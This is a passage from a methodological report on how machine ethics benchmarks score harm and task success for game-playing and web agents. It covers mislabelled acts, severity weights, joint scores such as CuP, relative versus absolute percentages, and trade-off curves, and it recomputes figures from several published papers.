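Wrong labels can make a real reduction in harm look smaller. Suppose the baseline commits ten harmful acts per game and the changed agent commits eight, but the benchmark also flags three harmless acts by each. Measured harm then falls from 13 acts to 11, or about 15%, when the true reduction is 20%.

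Labelling errors can also create a false gain if one agent triggers more of the wrong labels than the other. More training runs don't solve this, because the labels are fixed in the game's code. An agent that repeats a mislabelled act in every episode adds the same error every time, so averaging over runs gives a more precise but still wrong number.

Disputed labels matter most when the difference between two harm scores is small. In an average over 25 games, one label triggered once per episode in one game changes the score by 0.04. GALAD's harm score is 0.22 lower than that of CMPS, so five or six disputed labels could account for the difference. It would take about 22 such labels to account for the 0.87 difference between CALM and CMPS in the same study (own calculations). Fewer labels could produce either difference if an agent triggers the same label many times per episode.

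The oracle avoids whatever is labelled as harmful, even when the label is wrong, so its very low harm score is no evidence that the labels are correct. The results for CMPS and GALAD are better evidence because both learned their moral judgements from other sources.

### What a total adds together

Ammanabrolu and colleagues responded to the disagreement by dropping severity from their main harm score. This removes a noisy part of the labels but still involves a choice of weights, because counting every act once gives a killing the same weight as a trespass. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their degrees of severity as ordinal, meaning that they rank acts without measuring how much worse one is than another. Yet adding the degrees up treats a killing as exactly as bad as three trespasses.

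The weights given to different harms can decide which agent looks better. If a killing counts as 3 and a trespass as 1, an agent that kills one person scores 3 and looks less harmful than an agent that trespasses four times and scores 4. If a killing counted as 100, the trespassing agent would look less harmful.

Papers seldom test other weights. Ammanabrolu and colleagues come close with a second set of results in an appendix, which includes severity and leaves out harm to the agent itself. The order of the average harm scores stays the same, with GALAD lowest, then CMPS, CMPS+, CALM and NAIL. The order is less stable in individual games. CALM does less harm than CMPS in Deadline, Suspended and Witness by the main score, but more by the appendix score. The reverse happens in Zork II. The appendix score changes two things at once, so these reversals can't be attributed to severity alone.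 They do show that two harm scores can rank the same agents differently in the same game, which matters when papers use different scores.

An experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues shows that a total can hide details. They built Utility Shaping, a version of CMPS whose classifier estimates how pleasant a situation is instead of how immoral an act is. Utility Shaping penalises commands whose pleasantness estimate falls below a threshold.

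| | CMPS | Utility Shaping |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harm score | 1.90 | 2.44 |
| Harm score from acts of severity 3 only | 0.054 | 0.040 |
| Task score | 3.64% | 3.96% |

Utility Shaping does 28% more harm overall (own calculation) but less of the gravest kind, which includes killing, rape and torture. The paper's text gives the reduction in grave harm as 34%, but the figures printed beside it fall from 0.054 to 0.040, a reduction of 26%, or at most 28% allowing for rounding. Dividing the difference by 0.040 instead of 0.054 would give 35%.

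Which agent is better therefore depends on how much worse a killing is than a trespass. If the weights for lesser acts stay at 1 and 2, the two agents score the same when an act of severity 3 has a weight of about 120 (own calculation). Many people would consider a killing at least 120 times as bad as a trespass, and they should prefer Utility Shaping if they trust the figures.

Those figures warrant caution because grave acts are rare. The scores correspond to one such act in about 56 episodes for CMPS and one in 75 for Utility Shaping. If the averages cover the last 50 episodes of each of the 125 experiments, CMPS agents committed about 113 grave acts and Utility Shaping agents about 83 (own calculations). A few agents that had each learned to repeat the same killing could produce that difference. If papers reported the number of acts at each severity, readers could apply their own weights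 and see how few grave acts a comparison rests on.

### Counting only clean successes

Some benchmarks combine harm and task success by counting a task as done only if the agent broke no rule. Levy and colleagues call their version *completion under policy*, or CuP:

CuP = (1/T) Σ Cₜ · 1[Vₜ = 0]

CuP is the share of tasks that an agent completes without breaking a rule. It equals (1/T) Σₜ Cₜ[Vₜ = 0], where T is the number of tasks, Cₜ is 1 if the agent completed task t and 0 otherwise, and Vₜ is the number of rules it broke. The bracket is 1 if Vₜ is zero and 0 otherwise. An agent can't raise its CuP by doing nothing, since it gets no credit for unfinished tasks. The three agents that Levy and colleagues tested completed 24.3% of tasks on average, with a CuP of 15.0%, so they broke a rule in about 38% of the tasks they completed.

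Much stronger agents still have this gap. Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026), in *ShellBench*, gave 19 recent models 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion for correctness and for safety. The 84,600 attempts divide as follows (own calculation from the paper's counts):

| | Work fully correct | Work not fully correct |
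|---|---:|---:|
| No safety failure | 42.9% | 40.0% |
| At least one safety failure | 5.4% | 11.7% |

Among the fully correct attempts, 11.2% failed a safety criterion, compared with 22.6% of the others. As in the robot tests, failure and harm tended to occur together, the opposite of what one would expect if progress on a task required harm.

The table also shows a weakness of joint measures. More than two thirds of the attempts with a safety failure would have failed anyway because they were not fully correct. A developer could prevent every safety failure in those attempts without changing the pass rate.

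The safety failures in ShellBench also differ widely in kind. Koc and colleagues do not rate their severity, and an agent can fail some criteria by omission. In one task, 646 of 846 attempts failed because the proposed plan did not account for a school pickup, though no child was actually left waiting. A language model graded most of the tasks. When people checked a sample of its safety verdicts, they confirmed 81 of 84 passes but only 10 of 17 failures. The sample is small, but it suggests that the 11.2% figure may be too high.

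A joint score can also rise because an agent has become more capable and no more careful. Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SkillHarness*, tested a method that lets web agents learn reusable skills along with conditions for using them safely. On ST-WebAgentBench, using the model GPT-5.4-mini, they report:

| | Tasks completed | CuP | Completed with a broken rule (own calculation) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
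| Without learned skills | 17.5% | 14.2% | 3.3% |
| With SkillHarness | 38.9% | 31.3% | 7.6% |

CuP more than doubled, but so did the share of tasks that the agent completed while breaking a rule. Among completed tasks, the share with a broken rule barely changed, from about 19% to about 20%. On these totals, the whole improvement in CuP comes from the agent completing more tasks. Safety benchmarks for language models may likewise partly measure general capability.

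The results for the two websites in the test are more mixed. On GitLab, a site for software projects, the share of completions that were clean fell from 100% to 85%, while on SuiteCRM, a customer database, it rose from 25% to 75% (own calculations). However, no fixed weighting of the two sites reproduces the overall figures. For the agent without learned skills, the completion rates imply that SuiteCRM supplied 3% of the tasks, while the CuP figures imply 26%. This discrepancy is a reason to treat the totals with some care.

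CuP also depends on how many rules the testers write. An agent that kept each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get through 95% of one-rule tasks without breaking a rule, but only 60% of ten-rule tasks. Levy and colleagues found a similar fall, from a CuP of 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on those with the most rules, although completion hardly changed. CuP also varies with how attempts are counted. Levy and colleagues give an agent credit if any of three attempts succeeds, and their best agent reached a CuP of 20% this way. All three of its attempts succeeded without breaking a rule on only 5% of tasks.

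### Separate scores and fixed limits

Separate scores for harm and task success avoid several of these problems, but an agent can then score well on one of them for a bad reason. In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) define an action as safe only if it meets all three of their conditions: it accomplishes what the user wanted, stays within the authority the user granted and is free of instructions planted by an attacker. They recommend reporting each condition separately.

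A single score can leave out a kind of harm entirely. Many safety tests record only whether a model refused a malicious request and complied with a harmless one. Two agents may both comply with a harmless request to tidy a folder, one using a tool limited to that folder and the other using a tool with access to the whole account. These tests give both agents the same score, although the second exceeded its authority.

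Separate averages don't show whether the harm happened in the successful attempts or the failed ones. The four-way table for ShellBench does, and readers can calculate the completion rate, the violation rate and the joint score from it. Boudier's method loses the most information. It adds average progress and a morality score into one number, so an agent can offset harm with progress, and how much progress it needs depends on how the two measures happen to be scaled.

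Research on safe reinforcement learning usually treats harm as a limit instead of giving it a price. The agent has to

maximise E[R] subject to E[H] ≤ d

where E[R] is its expected reward, E[H] is its expected harm and d is the most harm that its designers will accept. Nobody needs to decide how many points a harmful act is worth, but somebody has to choose d, and the choice can determine the winner. Among CALM, CMPS and the oracle agent in Jiminy Cricket, CALM has the highest task score if the limit on the harm score is 3.5. With a limit of 2 the winner is CMPS, and with a limit of 1 only the oracle qualifies.

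CuP sets a limit of zero on each task, whereas the constraint above applies to an average over many episodes. An agent that causes no harm in 99 episodes and 200 points of harm in the hundredth still meets an average limit of 2. If such an episode would be unacceptable, the designers need a limit for single episodes or a separate limit for seriously harmful acts. An agent also gains nothing by reducing its harm below the limit, so if d were 2, two agents with harm scores of 0.1 and 1.9 would be ranked by their task scores alone.

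## Stating gains and costs as percentages

Few readers know what a harm score of 1.90 means, so researchers usually report the change as a percentage. The percentage depends on which score they divide by and how they average over games. For the task score, it also depends on whether they first subtract the score an agent would get by chance.

### Dividing by the baseline

CMPS lowers the average harm score in Jiminy Cricket from 3.13 to 1.90, a reduction of 1.23, or 39% of the baseline score. However, Hendrycks and colleagues give the reduction as 64% in the text of their results. The caption of their main table does give 39%, but for harm per percent of progress, which happened to fall by the same proportion. A reader can check such a figure by applying it to the baseline. A 64% cut would have left a harm score of 1.13.

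Dividing by the new score instead of the old one gives 1.23 / 1.90, or 65%, which is close to the printed figure. The match is exact in another version of Hendrycks and colleagues' paper, which includes the game Suspended instead of Sherlock. There the harm score falls by 1.17, from 3.17 to 2.00, and the reported reduction is 58.5%, which is 1.17 / 2.00. Dividing by the old score would give 36.9%.

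Several other percentages in the paper fit the same pattern (own calculations in the last two columns):

| Change | Before | After | Printed reduction | Divided by old value | Divided by new value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harm score, CALM to CMPS | 3.13 | 1.90 | 64% | 39% | 65% |
| The same in the other version | 3.17 | 2.00 | 58.5% | 36.9% | 58.5% |
| Harm from the gravest acts, CMPS to Utility Shaping | 0.054 | 0.040 | 34% | 26% | 35% |
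| Running time in hours | 5.04 | 3.95 | 28% | 22% | 28% |
| Peak memory in gigabytes | 9.06 | 2.52 | 360% | 72% | 260% |

The last two rows describe a software change that reduced the computing resources needed for training. Neither division gives the 360% printed for memory, but the figure matches the ratio of the old value to the new one, which is 3.6. A program can't use 360% less memory, because a 100% reduction would leave none. Readers can spot this kind of error without seeing the data, but the 64% and the 28% are harder to catch because both are plausible.

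If the true reduction is r, dividing by the new value gives r / (1 − r), so the error is larger for more effective interventions. A reduction of 10% becomes 11%, and one of 50% becomes 100%. The oracle's reduction from 3.13 to 0.13, which is 96%, would become more than 2,300%. The 64% figure is correct for the reverse comparison, since CALM does about 64% more harm than CMPS.

A figure in the paper about the course of training is also labelled "60% reduction". The label appears to refer to the harm that agents accumulate over the whole of training, while the 39% describes their last 50 episodes, so both percentages could be right. An agent that learned slowly would do a lot of harm in training but might still behave well at the end. Hendrycks and colleagues plot the cumulative totals without printing their values, so readers can't check which total was the denominator. If it was the CMPS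 total, the true reduction would be about 38%.

When a quantity rises, dividing the increase by the new value gives a smaller percentage than dividing it by the old one. This would explain why Ammanabrolu and colleagues report a 31.4% increase in harm from CMPS to CMPS+, since the rise is 46% of the CMPS score but 31% of the CMPS+ score. They also report a 6.3% gain in task score, although the rise from 3.39% to 3.62% is 6.8% of the CMPS score. The lower figure for harm weakens their own argument about the harmful effect of the extra data.

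Authors can prevent this confusion by printing both scores next to the percentage. They can also state the ratio directly, as in "CMPS does 61% as much harm as CALM", which makes the denominator clear.

### The 4% and the 25% in the GALAD abstract

In their abstract, Ammanabrolu and colleagues report that GALAD performs tasks 4% better and behaves harmfully 25% less often, each compared with a different agent. The 4% is a correct relative change. GALAD earns 3.76% of a game's points and CMPS+ earns 3.62%, and the difference of 0.14 percentage points is about 4% of 3.62. In a game worth 400 points, that is about half a point. A reader who sees only the abstract might think the gain was four percentage points, such as from finishing 50% of each game to finishing 54%.

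The second figure matches the fall in harm per percent of progress, from 0.44 for CMPS to 0.33 for GALAD, rather than the fall in the harm score, which was 15%. The appendix, where Ammanabrolu and colleagues take severity into account, supports this reading. Its caption gives a reduction of 25.4%, which is exactly the change in the ratio from 0.59 to 0.44, while the harm score fell by 16%, from 1.98 to 1.66. Rounding also adds a little, since the ratio falls by 23% when calculated from the printed averages (own calculation).

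Extra points also lower this ratio, so reporting the 25% beside a gain in task score counts those points twice. The word "frequency" in the abstract suggests a count of harmful acts, for which 15% is the right figure.

The comparison with each rival separately is as follows (own calculations from the main results):

| Compared with | Fall in harm score | Relative fall | Rise in task score | Relative rise |
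|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NAIL | 1.48 | 54% | 2.87 points | 322% |
| CALM | 1.09 | 46% | 0.28 points | 8% |
| CMPS | 0.22 | 15% | 0.37 points | 11% |
| CMPS+ | 0.90 | 42% | 0.14 points | 4% |

A weak baseline can greatly inflate a relative gain. In the NAIL row, a gain of less than three percentage points becomes 322% because NAIL earns less than 1% of the points.

The paper also states that GALAD shows over 50% more "socially beneficial" behaviour in games such as Ballyhoo and Suspect, but the results table has no column for beneficial acts. GALAD's harm in Suspect is 53% lower than that of CMPS+, but 21% higher than that of CMPS (own calculations). Less harm also doesn't imply more beneficial behaviour, because an agent can avoid stealing without helping anybody.

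### How averaging shapes the result

The 39% reduction in harm score for CMPS compares two averages over 25 games, and two of those games account for 52% of it. The score falls by 9.29 in Starcross and by 6.61 in Moonmist, out of a total reduction of 30.73 across all games. These and the other CMPS figures in this part are our own calculations from the per-game results of Hendrycks and colleagues.

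Moonmist is reasonable evidence, because both agents earn more than 9% of the points there. Starcross is weaker evidence, because neither agent makes any progress. Hendrycks and colleagues report in their appendix that a random agent has a harm score of 4.34 in Starcross. CALM's score of 10.76 is about two and a half times as high, so this baseline had learned harmful behaviour that earned it no points. Preventing that behaviour counts somewhat in CMPS's favour, but it is little evidence of how much performance an agent that plays well would lose by behaving ethically.

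Other ways of summarising the same 25 games give these results:

| Summary | Change in harm | Change in task score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Compare the averages over all games | −39% | −1% |
| Leave out Starcross and Moonmist | −26% | −2% |
| Average the games' own percentage changes | −30% | +7% |
| Take the median game | −29% | +1% |

Dropping the two largest reductions is bound to make an intervention look worse, so the 26% shows how much those two games matter but isn't a better estimate. A fairer version also drops the two games where harm rose most, Cutthroats and Seastalker, and gives a reduction of 29%. The median, the middle value when the games are ranked by percentage change, agrees with this. The comparison of averages is still the right measure of total harm across the test bed, because harmful acts in Starcross count as much as those in any other game. For the effect in a typical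 game, 29% or 30% is closer.

The 7% gain in task score shows a danger of averaging percentages. In The Lurking Horror, CMPS raises the task score from 0.39% to 0.90%. That is only about half a percentage point, but it is a relative gain of 131%, which adds more to the average than the losses in Ballyhoo and Sherlock combined take away. The calculation leaves out Starcross because CALM's score there is negative, which makes a percentage change meaningless.

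The change in task score is so close to zero that its sign depends on which games are included. CMPS scores 0.04 percentage points below CALM when the games include Sherlock, and 0.05 points above CALM in the version of the paper that has Suspended instead. The caption of the per-game table changes accordingly, from "without substantially reducing task performance" to "without reducing task performance".

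The starting points matter too. Hendrycks and colleagues report results for each of the five, and the relative changes vary widely (own calculations):

| Start of play | Change in harm | Task score, CALM | Task score, CMPS | Change in task score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Beginning | −41% | 3.57% | 3.39% | −5% |
| 20% of the way | −51% | 4.59% | 3.73% | −19% |
| 40% | −29% | 2.06% | 2.05% | 0% |
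| 60% | −22% | 3.10% | 4.02% | +30% |
| 80% | −42% | 4.31% | 4.92% | +14% |

CMPS does less harm from every start, which makes its ethical gain more convincing. It loses points mainly in the first part of the games, where the most points remain. The researchers pool the points from all five starts, so these early losses weigh more than the later gains. A simple average of the five rows would put CMPS ahead, at 3.62% compared with 3.53%. Because the sign of the difference depends on the averaging method, the results support a claim of "little change" but not one of a gain or a loss.

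A count of the games that improved is a useful check on an average if the count is correct. According to the text of the published paper, CMPS does less harm than CALM in 23 of 25 games. The table shows 22, with CMPS doing more harm in Cutthroats, Seastalker and Zork II. The other version has a similar discrepancy, with 22 in the text and 21 in the table.

Counting games changes the conclusions more for GALAD. Compared with CMPS, it does less harm in 12 games, more in 12 and the same in one. Three games (Suspended, Deadline and Zork I) account for 99% of the net reduction in harm. Compared with CMPS+, GALAD has a higher task score in 12 games, a lower one in 12 and the same in one. The median game therefore shows no improvement in either comparison in the abstract. But GALAD does less harm than CMPS+ in 20 of the 25 games (own calculations from the results of Ammanabrolu and colleagues).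 The abstract doesn't mention this comparison with the equal-data baseline, although its result is the most consistent of the three across games.

### Retained performance

An agent that chooses at random often earns some points. Since an ethics intervention can't easily take these away, counting them as performance makes the loss look smaller than it is. *Retained performance* corrects for this by measuring how much of the baseline's advantage over a random agent remains:

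retained performance = (S(changed) − S(random)) / (S(baseline) − S(random))

If a random agent scores 20 points on a task, the baseline agent 30 and the changed agent 24, the plain relative loss is 6 out of 30, or 20%. But the baseline scored only 10 points more than the random agent, and the changed agent keeps 4 of those points. Retained performance is therefore 40%, and 60% of the baseline's improvement over the random agent is lost.

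The correction makes little difference in Jiminy Cricket, because random play earns only 0.88% of the points. It matters much more in MACHIAVELLI, where the random agent scores 11.98. The calculations below use results from Hendrycks and colleagues for Jiminy Cricket and from Mujtaba and colleagues for MACHIAVELLI.

| Ethics intervention | Random | Baseline | Changed agent | Relative loss | Retained performance |
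|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CMPS | 0.88 | 3.68 | 3.64 | 1% | 99% |
| CMPS with oracle | 0.88 | 3.68 | 3.52 | 4% | 94% |
| Artificial conscience | 11.98 | 29.67 | 27.65 | 7% | 89% |
| Ethics classifier at α = 0.5 | 11.98 | 29.67 | 15.6 | 47% | 20% |
| Ethics classifier at α = 1 | 11.98 | 29.67 | 11.9 | 60% | 0% |
| Ethical instruction to LLaMA 2 | 11.98 | 12.84 | 12.39 | 4% | 48% |

With the classifier at half strength, the agent seems to lose about half its performance, but it loses four fifths of its advantage over random play. At full strength it loses all of that advantage, although its score is still 40% of the baseline's.

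The measure becomes unreliable when the baseline agent barely outperforms the random agent, as in the last row. LLaMA 2 beats the random agent by only 0.86 points, so losing less than half a point halves its retained performance. Neither percentage is informative here, and it is better to report only the three scores. In the single game Starcross, where CALM and the random agent score −0.09% and −0.10%, the formula gives −600% for CMPS. It is safer to average the scores over many games and then calculate retained performance than to calculate it for each game and average the results.

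Retained performance also depends on how the researchers define random play, so papers that report it should state the random agent's score and explain how the agent chooses its actions.

### What medicine has learned about relative and absolute figures

Medical researchers have long studied how percentages influence people's judgement. They call the relative change *relative risk reduction* and the plain difference *absolute risk reduction*. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives the example of breast cancer screening, where the same data can be described as a 25% lower risk of dying from the disease or as one fewer death among 1,000 women. Both descriptions are correct if screening lowers the number of deaths from four to three per 1,000 women.

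Wording can have a large effect, even on doctors. In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better*, researchers asked general practitioners to imagine themselves as a 55-year-old woman who could take a drug to prevent death from heart disease. When the question described a 50% lower risk over ten years, 90 of 132 (68%) said they would take it. When it described a rise from 98% to 99% in the chance of avoiding such a death, only 25 of 136 (18%) did. A fall in risk from 2% to 1% is a 50% reduction, so both questions could describe the same drug.

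This experiment can't isolate the effect of relative figures, because the second question also described survival instead of death and showed how low the initial risk was. But according to the systematic reviews summarised in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, people who see relative reductions perceive a larger effect and more often choose treatment than people who see absolute ones.

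Relative figures can also exaggerate drawbacks. *Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication* reports a survey about a medication that lowered the risk of heart disease but doubled the risk of breast cancer. The share of respondents who recommended it fell by more than two thirds when they saw only the relative increase in breast cancer risk, and by less when they saw that the absolute risk remained very low. The format appeared to make no difference for the heart disease benefit, and the researchers suggest this was because respondents already had a roughly accurate idea of how common heart disease was.

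These findings matter for an abstract that states the ethical gain in relative terms and the performance loss in percentage points, as an abstract about the early 15-game experiment could have done. Using relative figures for both would be more even-handed, although it could make a trivial loss of points look serious.

For outcomes with two possible values, such as survival or death, the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, a set of guidelines for reporting randomised trials, requires both the absolute and the relative effect, along with each group's result and the precision of the estimate. It also calls for researchers to specify in advance how they will aggregate each outcome, for instance by a median or a proportion. In Jiminy Cricket, such a rule would have settled whether to pool or average the starting points before anyone saw which agent did better.

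Many medical researchers don't follow the advice to report both absolute and relative effects. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites earlier reviews in which only 8% to 20% of trial reports gave both. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data*, which found 8%, suggests that the rule might be relaxed, because the rate in each group and either kind of effect can together give readers the full picture. This seems right for machine ethics too, since a reader with both agents' scores can quickly work out every percentage. Raw rates may also help people understand results. One review of risk communication found that people judged an effect more accurately when they saw the percentage affected with and without treatment than when they saw a relative reduction and the baseline risk.

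Adding the baseline to a relative figure may not be enough. In the experiment reported in *Laypersons' understanding of relative risk reductions*, respondents were largely insensitive to the size of the relative reduction, whether or not they saw the baseline risk. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for designers of decision aids, describes a format that gives the baseline first and then the number of additional people affected. For an agent, the equivalent would be "1.48 harmful acts per episode, reduced by 0.22".

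Some of this does not transfer easily to artificial agents. Readers can understand one fewer death among 1,000 women without explanation, but not a fall of 1.23 in a sum of severities. An absolute figure for harm therefore needs a unit and, ideally, an example of what the unit includes. CONSORT's rule on absolute and relative effects covers only binary outcomes, so it applies directly to the share of tasks that an agent completes without breaking a rule, but only by analogy to a harm score. The people in these experiments were patients, doctors and members of the public. Machine learning researchers may be better at reading percentages, but the general practitioners' answers are a reason not to assume so.

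### Rewriting an abstract

The sentence in the GALAD abstract could name one rival and give its scores. CMPS+ is a good choice because it trained on the same game data:

Over 25 text games, GALAD commits an average of 1.26 labelled harmful acts per episode of up to 100 commands, compared with 2.16 for CMPS+ (0.90 fewer, or 42%). It earns an average of 3.76% of the available points, compared with 3.62% for CMPS+ (0.14 percentage points more, or 4%).

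This sentence is longer than the original, but it reports a larger reduction in harm and shows how little of each game either agent completes. If there is room for a second sentence, it should give the scores of CMPS, the least harmful of the earlier agents: 1.48 harmful acts per episode and 3.39% of the points.

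## Plotting and summarising the trade-off curve

Most ethics interventions have a strength setting, such as the penalty γ in CMPS. A plot can show results at many settings, whereas a percentage in an abstract covers only one. Each agent is a point on the plot, with its task score on one axis and its harm score on the other.

A *trade-off curve* and a *Pareto front* look alike when plotted but serve different purposes. A trade-off curve joins the results of one method as its strength varies, showing developers how much task performance is lost with each further reduction in harm. A Pareto front is the set of agents that no other available agent dominates, whichever method produced them. If another method does better than a given method at every strength, none of the given method's agents are on the front.

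Much of the guidance on fronts comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains agents for several goals at once. In the review by Vishwanath and colleagues, 13 machine ethics papers take this approach and 14 use ordinary reinforcement learning. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, object to the common practice of merging all goals into one reward and adjusting it until the agent behaves acceptably, because engineers then settle the trade-off partly by guesswork. The decision belongs to whoever is responsible for the outcome, such as a government that manages a reservoir. If those people can see a range of agents and how each one scores, they can choose for themselves.

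### Drawing the plot

A plot that supports a claim about the cost of ethical behaviour takes six steps:

1. Run the method at several strengths, including zero and the maximum, and add settings where the scores change fastest.
2. Choose any setting that the paper will recommend on separate games, which play no part in the final results.
3. Train several agents with different seeds at each setting.
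4. Plot every method on the same axes, and make the axes long enough to include the unchanged agent.
5. Mark the dominated agents, but keep them on the plot.
6. Add the trivial baselines: random play, doing nothing, stopping early and mixtures of existing agents.

The second step guards against luck. If a team tries ten settings on the test games and recommends the one that scores best, part of that setting's lead is probably due to chance.

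### The curve for test-time policy shaping

The study by Mujtaba and colleagues is a good case to work through, because it includes several strengths and several rival agents. For each kind of conduct in MACHIAVELLI, the researchers trained a classifier on the benchmark's training games. During play, they combined the classifier with an agent that they had already trained for reward:

π(a) = (1 − α) · P_agent(a) + α · P_classifier(a)

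Here π(a) is the final probability of action a. P_agent gives higher probability to actions with high Q-values, and P_classifier to actions classified as free of, say, deception. The formula is equivalent to sampling each action from P_classifier with probability α and from P_agent otherwise.

Mujtaba and colleagues chose their ten test games by dropping two very long ones and then picking those in which the ten kinds of violation were most prominent, according to their appendix. They used the labels for this, not any agent's results, so the selection shouldn't favour their method. However, the ten came from the benchmark's 30 test games, which its makers had chosen because agents trained for reward behaved badly in them. The curve therefore describes games in which points and harm tend to go together, and the trade-off may be milder in the benchmark's other 104 games.

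The team trained one agent per game for 50,000 steps and played each game ten times. The table shows the averages, along with retained performance (the share of the advantage over random play that remains) and dominance, which were both calculated for this report. RL-AC is the agent with the artificial conscience. The table omits the oracle because it reads the benchmark's labels, so a developer could not deploy it.

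| Agent | Game points | Total violations | Retained performance | Dominated by |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Unchanged agent | 29.67 | 162.05 | 100% | |
| RL-AC | 27.65 | 105.70 | 89% | |
| Shaping, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106.0 | 41% | RL-AC |
| Shaping, α = 0.4 | 16.7 | 101.8 | 27% | |
| Shaping, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 | 20% | |
| Shaping, α = 0.6 | 14.9 | 99.0 | 17% | |
| Shaping, α = 0.8 | 13.0 | 96.4 | 6% | |
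| Shaping, α = 1 | 11.9 | 94.7 | 0% | |
| LLaMA 2 | 12.84 | 103.58 | 5% | Shaping, α = 0.4 |
| LLaMA 2 with ethical instruction | 12.39 | 96.98 | 2% | Shaping, α = 0.8 |
| Random | 11.98 | 100 | 0% | Shaping, α = 0.6 |

In their conclusion, Mujtaba and colleagues report the 62-point fall in violations at α = 0.5 but leave out the loss of game points, which they do state in their results section. The full table shows that 56 points of the fall have already occurred at α = 0.2, and that RL-AC achieves the same 56-point fall while losing only two game points.

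The curve is very steep at the start. Moving α from 0 to 0.2 lowers the score by more than ten game points, which is 59% of the total loss between α = 0 and α = 1 (own calculation). This is probably because the classifier doesn't take the game's rewards into account and regularly diverts the agent from the route it has learned. According to the formula, at α = 0.2 the trained agent has about a 1% chance of making 20 choices in a row without the classifier stepping in. Testing settings such as 0.02 and 0.05 would fill the widest gap in the curve, where the best compromises may well lie.

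The researchers also applied shaping to RL-AC. At α = 0.2, the combination scores 18.3 points with 104.0 violations. Compared with RL-AC alone, it scores more than nine points lower and reduces violations by less than two.

### What the published figure leaves out

Mujtaba and colleagues plot the results of shaping in a figure they call a Pareto front. It has five trade-off curves, one for each of the five most frequent kinds of violation, with shaping applied at four strengths from 0.2 to 0.8. The figure shows no other method. Its horizontal axis runs from about 12 to 20 points, so the unchanged agent and RL-AC would fall well beyond the right-hand edge, but the random agent would fit.

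Adding RL-AC would have shown readers that the nearest alternative earns eight more game points than the mildest plotted setting. The plotted settings would not have looked useless, because RL-AC dominates none of them. Each has a lower score than RL-AC for all five kinds of violation.

The five curves in the main figure are smooth, with fewer violations at each higher strength. The other five, which Mujtaba and colleagues put in the appendix, are less regular. The scores for killing are 104.0, 89.9, 98.9 and 74.1 at strengths of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The agent at 0.6 kills more often than the one at 0.4 and earns fewer points, so its point on the curve is dominated by the neighbouring one. The fairness and spying curves each have such a point too. The researchers attribute the weaker curves for killing and fairness to classifiers trained on few examples. Chance may also contribute, since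 killings are rare and each agent played each game only ten times.

Another figure in the paper, also labelled a Pareto front, shows an experiment in which the team steered RL-AC towards more violations. As α rises, the agents score fewer points and do more harm. The label fits only if the goal is more deception or killing, as it was in that experiment. If the goal is more points and less harm, as is usual, the mildest setting dominates nearly all the others.

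### Comparing the curve with a mixture of agents

An intervention can lower both harm and points simply by making the agent less competent. A reader can check whether it does more than that by comparing it with a deliberately crude alternative that mixes two existing agents.

Suppose a developer already has RL-AC and a random agent and lets a weighted coin decide before each game which of them plays. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the rule for such mixtures, which is that their expected scores are the weighted averages of their members' scores. If RL-AC plays 23% of the games, the result is

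points = 0.23 × 27.65 + 0.77 × 11.98 ≈ 15.6

violations = 0.23 × 105.70 + 0.77 × 100 ≈ 101.3

Shaping at α = 0.5 earns the same 15.6 points with 100.1 violations, so the classifiers lower the violation total by about one point more than a coin toss would. The next table repeats the calculation for other shaping strengths and adds a mixture of the unchanged agent with random play (own calculations).

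| Strength | Game points | Violations with shaping | Violations, RL-AC and random | Violations, unchanged agent and random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 19.2 | 106.0 | 102.6 | 125.3 |
| 0.4 | 16.7 | 101.8 | 101.7 | 116.6 |
| 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 | 101.3 | 112.7 |
| 0.6 | 14.9 | 99.0 | 101.1 | 110.2 |
| 0.8 | 13.0 | 96.4 | 100.4 | 103.6 |

The last column is the right comparison for a developer who can't retrain the agent, since RL-AC has to be trained to avoid violations. For that developer, shaping is clearly better than a coin flip, by 19 points at α = 0.2. For a developer who already has RL-AC, the milder shaping settings don't reduce total violations any further, and the stronger ones reduce them by a few points but leave the task score very low.

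Research on fair classifiers has used a similar test for some years. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains that the test is needed because separate plots of fairness and accuracy don't show whether a model became fairer only by becoming less accurate. The study evaluated 17 methods of reducing bias and found that both fairness and performance fell in 25% of the scenarios. A tool called Fairea provides the crude alternative by overwriting a growing share of the original model's predictions. *Diversity Drives Fairness* (2024) reports that its new method outperformed this baseline in 87.7% of cases, while earlier methods lost on both fairness and performance in between 6.4% and 29.2% of cases, depending on the method. Comparison with the original model remains more common. *Bias Mitigation for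 Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey, found it in 254 of 308 experiments and describes it as the minimum requirement.

Mujtaba and colleagues have a good reply to the mixture test. Each of their agents steers away from one kind of conduct, so the total over ten kinds mostly measures behaviour that nobody was trying to change. On the targeted kinds, shaping does much better (the mixtures are own calculations, at 15.6 points):

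| Kind of violation | RL-AC | RL-AC and random | Shaping at α = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Intending harm | 113.78 | 103.2 | 75.32 |
| Deception | 98.38 | 99.6 | 78.91 |
| Unfairness | 120.55 | 104.7 | 99.92 |
| Killing | 102.31 | 100.5 | 100.97 |

Shaping scores lower than the mixture on all ten kinds except killing. A developer worried mainly about deception therefore gets something from shaping that RL-AC does not provide. The physical harm result is uncertain, because Mujtaba and colleagues report the value at α = 0.5 as 85.16 in the main results but 104 in the table of significance tests. The first value fits the neighbouring settings better (89.8 at 0.4 and 81.8 at 0.6). With the second, the mixture would score slightly lower than shaping.

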